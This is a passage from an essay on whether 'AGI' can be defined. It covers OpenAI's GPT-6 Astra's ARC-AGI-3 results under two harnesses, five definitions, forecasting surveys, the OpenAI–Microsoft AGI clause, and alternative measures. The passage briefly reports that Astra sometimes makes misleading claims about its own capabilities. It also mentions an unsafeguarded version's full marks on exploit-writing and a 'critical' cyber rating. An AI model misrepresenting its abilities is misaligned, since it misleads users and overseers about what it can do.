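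The last of these mattered most. A model plays a game through many separate requests, and in each one it can use only what the harness sends. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, kept only the notes Astra wrote. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also carried Astra's hidden reasoning forward and condensed the conversation when it grew too long.

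OpenAI lets users set how much effort Astra puts into reasoning. Across these settings, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and from 96.7 to 99.9 per cent with the adapter. The standard harness therefore seems to test how well a model decides what to write down, as well as how well it plays. Astra was also more than three times as fast with the adapter on the games it solved both ways.

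There are reasons to prefer either score. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness, and only a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies. But the people who set the human baseline didn't lose their train of thought after every move, so the adapter may be closer to the conditions they played under. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines.

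Ignoring the harness can also make people misjudge how fast models are improving. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. Sol's figure came from the official one. According to The Decoder, Sol had scored 38.3 per cent in July with settings similar to those of OpenAI's harness. The fair comparisons are therefore 7.8 with 62.7 in the official harness, or 38.3 with 99.9 under settings similar to OpenAI's. Either is a very large improvement in a few months.

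*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November, but again only with the provider adapter. In the standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The test can therefore measure further improvement only in the standard harness.

Two results from other systems support ARC Prize's warning that a full score does not prove AGI. TechRepublic reports that Nvidia reached 100 per cent by adding memory and tools to Claude Opus 5, which scores about 30 per cent on its own. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 contest with a system that scored 72.56 per cent on the contest's version of the games. It built the system for that contest, and the score is not evidence that the system could draft a contract.

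### Astra against five definitions

There is no shared test for AGI, but anyone can apply a given definition to Astra. The table shows the results for five definitions.

| Definition | Is Astra AGI? | Open choice that decides | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Probably not | Which tasks | Trials in physical industry or in war |
| Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) | Arguably yes | How well | An accepted measure of self-understanding |
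| OpenAI's Charter (2018) | Undecided | Which tasks | A comparison with human workers |
| *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | Probably not | Under what conditions | Astra's score on the battery |
| ARC Prize's skill acquisition | Not shown | Which tasks | Efficiency at skills outside the games |

Gubrud's definition requires systems to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations. Astra can lay out a circuit board in engineering software, which is one such phase, but nobody has reported that it can run a mine or plan a battle. If the definition covered only tasks that people do at a screen, Astra would come much closer to meeting it. Whether Astra is "usable" for a military cyberattack also depends on the version. Without its safeguards, it got full marks on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but the version OpenAI sells refuses to write such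 attacks.

Goertzel and Pennachin asked for problem-solving in a variety of contexts, which Astra has, and for the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created. The ARC games are a good example of such problems. They also asked for a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control. OpenAI reports that Astra makes misleading claims about its own capabilities less often than Sol did, which is a modest kind of self-understanding. The definition sets no threshold for "reasonable", so an examiner with a low standard would have to call Astra an AGI.

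Goertzel himself does not consider Astra AGI. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it only does things he could do on his own, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He did not mention a creative spark in his 2007 definition, so either he has raised his standard or he always had a stricter one in mind than he wrote down.

The Charter requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic noticed that OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark of such work, out of the launch results, and EconoTimes (2026) still found no result in late October. The results OpenAI did publish mostly compare Astra with other AI models. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and Sol scored 18.1, but without a human score nobody can tell whether Astra outperforms a competent employee. Even a good GDPval result would leave open whether "most"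 work includes nursing and bricklaying. If it does, Astra doesn't meet the Charter's definition, even if it handles spreadsheets well.

The educated-adult battery is easier to apply in principle, because a machine must get full marks in ten domains. Its published results cover GPT-4 and GPT-5, but not Astra. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and Astra's verdict probably depends on the same ability. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes and search earlier text when a job outgrows the amount of text it can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably treat that as one ability covering for the lack of another. But when an interviewer suggested to Brockman that AGI might require a model that learns continuously, he said that whether memory sits inside the model or in a scratchpad is a detail, and that what matters is whether the system can learn from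 its user and adapt. The two sides could therefore agree on how Astra uses its notes and disagree about whether that counts as memory.

Astra did best on the definition of AGI as skill-acquisition efficiency, but its examiners still said it was not AGI. With the adapter, Astra was at least as efficient as people on the games when efficiency is measured in actions, but far less efficient when it is measured in money. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, while the cheapest of its Astra runs cost over $17,000. If that run had covered a hundred games, it would have cost about $173 a game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, would also count the training, and told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. These comparisons alone don't settle whether Astra meets ARC Prize's definition, which covers any skill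 a human can acquire, because the games are a small sample of those skills.

### Earlier announcements

Well before Astra, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in their 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, on the grounds that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. The first large language models were already general when they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. On this view, Astra's release changed only the level of intelligence.

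Agüera y Arcas's argument depends on the factual claim that predicting the next word takes so much knowledge of the world that a system able to do it can attempt almost anything. In people, language is more separate from reasoning. Some patients who lose their speech to brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that the two are not so cleanly separated in language models. He may be right, but his argument supports only the claim that these models can attempt many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues had already objected to the 2023 claim on the grounds that attempting a task badly is not enough.

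Early in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* comment that current systems already have human-level general intelligence. They reasoned that a machine need not be good at everything, since no individual person is. The philosopher Edward Feser, apparently replying to them, objected that they had no serious definition of intelligence and therefore no serious account of how to detect it. He thought their evidence amounted to a stale appeal to the Turing test, which cannot distinguish real intelligence from a clever simulation.

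Briggs (2026), in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail*, quotes Feser with approval and then attacks a looser claim from the same weeks. The investment firm Sequoia had defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and pointed to an AI agent that did a recruiter's search in 31 minutes. Astra easily meets this definition, and many children would too. The definition, which Sequoia admitted was imprecise, leaves all five choices open.

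Briggs denies that solving problems shows intelligence, because any model produces outputs from its data. He still proposes a test in which developers would train a model only on mathematics up to school algebra, cut off all new input, and see whether it came up with complex numbers or calculus. The test's conditions are unusually strict, but a reader of his blog pointed out that companies could easily cheat and that many school textbooks already mention complex numbers. The test also fits badly with the rest of his argument, because if no output can distinguish intelligence from mimicry, rediscovering calculus can't either.

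### One claim and five families of definitions

Aguilera Briones did a similar exercise more formally in June 2026, using a framework he calls DAF-AGI. He took one claim, that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definitions.

| What the family measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
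| Economic substitution for workers | Undecided, for lack of evidence about jobs |
| Position on a scale of levels | No, only "Emerging" |
| Human ability profile | No, because of weak memory and other gaps |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No, because of low scores on new puzzles |

His sixth group consists of people who think that no single definition is possible or desirable, and they decline to give a verdict.

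Aguilera Briones argues that the claim sounds stronger than it is because it joins an easy requirement to a demanding comparison. "Many cognitive tasks" lets the claimant choose the tasks, while "a well-educated adult" suggests someone with a full set of abilities, including remembering yesterday's events. A machine could beat such a person at 50 chosen tasks and still lack abilities that every such person has. He says nobody can judge whether the claim is true until its author chooses between the two readings.

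Aguilera Briones also graded the families on five criteria, including whether the definition specifies whom to compare the machine with and whether its standard stays the same over time. The performance family, the only one under which the system counts as AGI, got the lowest mark on four of the five. That is a useful warning, but it rests on the judgment of one person, who chose the definitions, sorted them into families, wrote the claim and did all the scoring. He tried a different grouping and got the same divergence, but he devised that one too. He concedes all this, calls the result a plausibility argument, and asks others to repeat the work.

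His evidence is also from 2024 and 2025, and part of it is out of date. The low scores on new puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2, where the best contest entry of 2025 reached 24 per cent. Faisal reports that the best entry of 2026 reached 91.25 per cent, and OpenAI reports 95 per cent for Astra. Anyone who still denies that such systems are AGI under this family of definitions now needs a different reason, such as the narrowness of the games. The verdict on economic substitution hasn't changed, because the necessary evidence is still missing.

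### Facts and words

The philosopher David Chalmers tests whether a dispute is only about a word by having the parties stop using the word and seeing whether they still disagree. Much of the argument about AGI disappears under this test. Without the term, Marcus and Brockman could agree that Astra is a large advance, that it scored 62.7 and 99.9 per cent in two harnesses, and that OpenAI had published no GDPval result. Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree that language models attempt an enormous range of tasks and that they learn less well than people do.

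Some of the remaining questions are factual. More testing would show whether Astra does office work better than the people now employed to do it, and how it scores on the educated-adult battery. Whether notes in a file amount to memory is partly a question about the word "memory" and partly a factual question about whether a system that relies on notes fails in ways that a person with a memory does not. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such failures on projects that last for weeks, and this could be tested.

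No amount of testing would settle some other disagreements. Johnson asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, a question that no GDPval score can resolve. Feser thinks behaviour is the wrong kind of evidence, so he could accept every result in this dispute and still deny that Astra is intelligent.

Walsh's promise is the easiest of these to test, by giving Astra and a class of eight-year-olds the same simple tasks. If the children did better on a few of them, Astra would not match every human ability, and Walsh would not have to eat his hat. Agüera y Arcas could accept that result without changing his mind, because he has claimed only that such systems are general, which he thinks they have been since 2023.

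## Does the vagueness do harm, and should the term be sharpened, replaced or dropped?

A vague word does little harm in conversation, because people can ask each other what they mean, but it can do more harm when a forecast or a contract depends on it.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked when the world would have "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They also asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, they told the researchers to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service, and to consider what machines could do, whether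 or not anyone would use them. The combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

Those forecasts are now old, and they were already changing quickly. A survey one year earlier had put HLMI in 2060 and full automation in 2164. But every survey in the series put the two dates more than sixty years apart. The first, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), put full automation 122 years away.

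The gap is odd because an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could do every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why researchers forecast it later. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question followed questions about particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Some researchers may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

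A sharper definition would probably not have closed the gap. Both wordings already settle the five open choices fairly well, since they include all tasks or occupations, compare machines with human workers, require better and cheaper work, rule out human help and allow no exceptions. The question format also affected the answers when the definition stayed the same. Researchers who named a year for a given probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

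The label HLMI causes a different problem, because forecasters use it for different things. A 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used it for "human-level machine intelligence", which machines would reach when they could collectively do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. This wording replaces "most" with a number and fixes the comparison group at one date, so the standard can't shift as the workforce changes. But "collectively", like the plural "systems" in Gubrud's definition, would let a large set of narrow programs qualify. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* uses HLMI for AI that is better than people at every *cognitive* task, and reports a median forecast of 2030. The gap between 2030 and 2047 doesn't show that experts now expect the same thing 17 years earlier, because the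 two dates are for different targets and came from different people. Epoch AI describes forecasters who gave the same 2030 median, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals.

Even specialists can mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the gap of about 69 years, but describes HLMI as the ability to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The researchers in 2023 answered a question about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The misquoted definition is much easier to meet, so the gap looks like a reasonable response to two very different targets.

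Some newer forecasts avoid these labels or narrow them. Legg, for example, now gives dates for "minimal AGI", the lower of his two stages. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asks when a model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this by 2030, the median member of the public by 2037, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) by 2028. These dates differ by up to nine years, but all three groups were forecasting the same event, and a benchmark can be used to check which was right. They also predicted how long the tasks that models can complete would be by the end of 2026, so part of the forecast can be checked soon.

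### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. Under the agreement, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' announcements. At first, the only public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, and Willison points out that such an agreement needs a more concrete definition.

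The agreement also left the decision about AGI to a company with a stake in it. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported a more exact definition from a 2023 agreement. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The word "ability" was still open to dispute, since somebody would have to judge what a system could earn before it had earned it. Fletcher and Khan also ask whether the AI must create new economic value itself, or whether ordinary profits from products would count.

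In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. A good deal of money still depended on the term, because OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its access to OpenAI's models would last through 2032, even if they reached AGI.

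In the final change, on 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause was no longer in force, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. According to a report that Siegler quotes, Brockman confirmed in September that the term AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

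Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this changes how companies behave even when the technology stays the same, because it can reward delay and ambiguity. OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. After April, neither company had anything to lose from use of the term. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* counts 129 days from the new agreement to the briefing at which Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", without claiming to establish his motives.

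Vagueness alone does not explain the clause's end. The Decoder cites a report that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft thought might break its contract with OpenAI. The loose wording may have helped in 2019, when the two companies could not have agreed on a test for AGI but could agree to use the term. But they ended up with dates and a cap on payments, which can be applied without a theory of intelligence.

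Courts may face the same difficulty. Fletcher and Khan describe filings in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that claim GPT-4 and two later versions had already achieved a form of AGI. To rule on that claim, a judge would first have to choose a definition of AGI.

### Sharpening the term

The best argument for a sharper definition is that it makes claims about AGI possible to refute. Nobody can show that Brockman is wrong to feel that AGI has arrived. If he had claimed that Astra gets full marks on the test battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, a grader could check the claim and, if it was false, see which abilities Astra lacked. Legg's division into minimal and full AGI helps forecasters in a similar way, because people who disagree about whether AGI must be able to compose symphonies can give a separate date for each level.

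Several people have sharpened the term, but in different ways. Legg's minimal AGI uses most people as its standard, while the battery uses a well-educated adult. Neither choice is a mistake, so there is no obvious way to settle which one is "really" AGI. The metre has a single definition because governments signed a treaty in 1875 and set up a body to maintain it. Nobody has that authority over AGI, and a company that sharpens the word after years of loose use can seem to be moving the goalposts, as Marcus complained about Legg.

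Aguilera Briones responds with an audit that looks beyond a definition's content to who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it. He compares a company's own definition to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which people would distrust even if it were technically sound. Under the original Microsoft agreement, OpenAI had written the public definition, stood to gain from a declaration and could make it alone. The expert panel changed only the last of these.

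### Replacing it with speed of adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence". Such a system could adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and also to do useful tasks people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues start from the claim that human intelligence isn't general. People are good at what mattered for their survival and bad at much else. Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the best chess player in history, plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program, and seems good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory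 and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains never have enough of these, so they can solve only a tiny share of possible problems.

They also argue that specialists beat generalists when resources are limited. A system that must both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably do worse at proteins than one that spends all its resources on them. This is a reason to build specialised systems, but people may still build a broad one or want to measure it, just as many employers hire people who are adequate at many tasks.

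Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, consistent and assessable, and seven definitions in their table each fail one of these criteria. Four of the seven are marked "not consistent", mostly because they use the word "general" for something limited to human abilities or paid work. That is an objection to the name, and an examiner could still test a machine against those definitions. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the name of a field's final goal matters because people who think humans are general may aim only to copy humans.

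Two other entries fail as "not feasible". One is Legg and Hutter's, because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. But universal intelligence is a scale, so it can still rank systems even if none can get the maximum score.

OpenAI's definition appears twice in the table, which gives only one reason per entry. It fails once because paid work is only a subset of tasks, and once because testers would have to keep adding benchmarks. Both criticisms can be true, but the second also applies to the proposed replacement. "Any task humans can do" covers at least as many tasks as "most economically valuable work", and Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define "utility", which determines which tasks beyond human ability count.

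Measuring learning speed also requires a rule for combining results across jobs. Suppose one system learns two new jobs in an hour each and a third in a year, while another learns each of the three in a week. The first is faster on the median job, but the second is faster on average and on its slowest job. Goldfeder and colleagues have a good reason to measure learning rather than a fixed list of skills, but their measure leaves open the same choices as the definitions they reject.

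### Dropping it, or keeping it loose

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that the term "AGI" makes researchers seem to agree on a goal when they don't, and lets them put off deciding which kinds of generality are worth having. They would prefer many specific goals, chosen with the help of more disciplines and communities. Wang made the related point that projects with the same label may need quite different methods.

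The founders of AGI research could answer that they were trying to escape specific goals, because a field that rewarded progress on separate problems had produced Deep Blue but shown very little interest in breadth. This is a fair defence of studying breadth, but breadth can be a specific goal too. For example, a laboratory could aim to build one system that learns any of fifty named jobs from a week of instruction, and outsiders could check whether it had succeeded.

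Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who describe AI as a "normal technology", object to treating AGI as a milestone. They argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects, because these come as people and organisations learn to use a technology. People could see that the first nuclear explosion had changed something without needing a definition, but a company's announcement of AGI would leave most people with nothing in particular to do.

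The main reply is that some capabilities could have effects faster than offices can reorganise. METR notes that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research, which would speed up later progress. But this is a stronger reason to watch for the automation of AI research, which is narrower than AGI and easier to look for, than to wait for a system that can also write contracts and teach history.

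Others are content to keep the term as a loose label, as Brockman does when he calls it blurry. This works well enough for naming a conference or telling a friend what a company is trying to build. METR is more careful, listing several definitions in its overview and then saying which one it will use for the rest of the document. That takes one sentence and doesn't commit anyone else to the same definition. But readers may repeat the term without the definition, as happened with HLMI.

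Aguilera Briones thinks people must agree on a definition beforehand only where something depends on whether AGI has been reached, as in an announcement of its arrival, a contract or a regulation. Research on how systems behave and what risks they pose can go on without the term.

### Making it relative to a choice of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, keeps the term but argues that "this system is AGI" has no meaning by itself. A claim must state a family of tasks, a distribution giving how often each task comes up, a way of scoring performance, and a budget for resources such as computing power, memory, time and tools. A system is then AGI relative to those choices if it meets nine requirements. To meet the breadth requirement, for example, it must reach a pass mark on tasks drawn from the distribution, failing no more often than a set rate. Other requirements cover learning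 within a task, benefiting from earlier tasks, combining skills, using tools and the system's ability to judge its own chances of success.

These cover four of the five choices that loose definitions leave open. Majumdar deliberately leaves out a comparison with people because he thinks human abilities vary too much to serve as a fixed baseline.

Majumdar's central result is that the same system can be AGI under one distribution of tasks and fail under another. Suppose a system handles every spreadsheet task and no telephone calls, and the tolerated failure rate is 10 per cent. It meets the breadth requirement if calls make up 5 per cent of the tasks and fails it if they make up half. The result is correct, but it follows almost directly from putting the distribution into the definition. The proof compares two extreme distributions, each with all its weight on a single task. It doesn't show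 how often two sensible distributions would give different verdicts, which is what a person choosing a test would want to know.

Majumdar also proves that if a system fails any task, moving enough of the distribution's weight onto that task will break the breadth requirement. He says that arbitrarily small changes are enough, but his theorem assumes a shift larger than the tolerated failure rate. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, a system that currently fails none of the tasks it meets would still pass after a 4 per cent shift, but one that already fails 4 per cent of the time could fail the requirement after a shift of just over 1 per cent. This suggests that systems that pass narrowly are fragile. Majumdar's proof that robustness cannot be universal has a similar gap, because it works only if the tolerated failure rate is zero.

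Majumdar also claims that no computer program can correctly certify AGI for every system, including itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, which says roughly that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, but Majumdar's systems have to stay within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could in principle run the system on every task and count the passes, so his claim looks doubtful in the cases that matter most for testing. Even where no method works for every system, testers can gather good evidence about a particular one.

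Some of the requirements also have strange consequences. For example, a system must do strictly better with tools than without them, so one that got full marks without tools could never count as AGI.

Majumdar concludes that dates for AGI are "category errors" unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and scoring. That seems right about dates given without these details, and forecasters can fix the problem by stating their target, as those who use task length do. His notation is more useful than his theorems because it works as a checklist of what a claim must include.

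### What people measure instead

Testers already use several measures that don't rely on a single AGI threshold, so they don't have to wait for this argument to end. The table compares three of them on the five open choices.

| Choice | Profile of abilities | Length of tasks | Named capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Tests of each ability | Software tasks | One dangerous kind of task |
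| Compared with whom | A sample of adults | Experts, by the time they need | Nobody |
| How well | Share of people outperformed | A chosen success rate, such as 80% | Able to do it |
| Conditions | Same instructions and tools | Partly settled; cost left open | Little or no human guidance |
| How results combine | Left open on purpose | One length of time | No need to combine |

A profile, such as Google DeepMind's, leaves out how much each weakness matters in practice.

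To measure the length of tasks a model can complete, testers time skilled people on a range of tasks, give the same tasks to the model, and work out the length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. An eight-hour result refers to how long the work takes a person, and the model may take much less time. Because the unit is time, progress from one hour to four is meaningful without any agreement on AGI. But the measure covers one field, and a model with an eight-hour result can still fail some ten-minute tasks. Eight hours is also far short of the projects in METR's working definition of AGI, which last for months. A three-month project takes one person about 500 working hours, more than sixty times as long as an eight-hour task.

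Developers' safety frameworks list particular capabilities and specify what the company will do when a model reaches them. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety tests and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Brockman's remarks about AGI at the same launch did not affect who could use these capabilities.

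"Well-protected" is vague, so there will be borderline cases here too. OpenAI also wrote the threshold and applied it to its own model, which is the kind of arrangement Aguilera Briones's audit is meant to expose. Reaching a named threshold doesn't show that a system is broadly capable, since a narrow hacking program could reach this one.

All three measures work best when someone can say clearly whether the task was done. Fletcher and Khan call such tasks "closed worlds" and contrast them with situations in which goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has written down the rules. A head teacher deciding whether to close a school in bad weather faces the second kind of situation, and people may never agree whether the decision was right. Tests of real work only partly solve this problem. OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, but Tech Trenches notes that it scores one-shot tasks,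 not work done over months in a job.

One way to assess open-ended work is to ask people who know both the work and the model. Tech Trenches describes how Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff about its earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. After follow-up questions, none thought it more likely than not that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software. Their answers cover work that no benchmark scores. But the group was small, its members had an interest in the result as Anthropic employees, and each had to decide what an entry-level researcher should be able to do.
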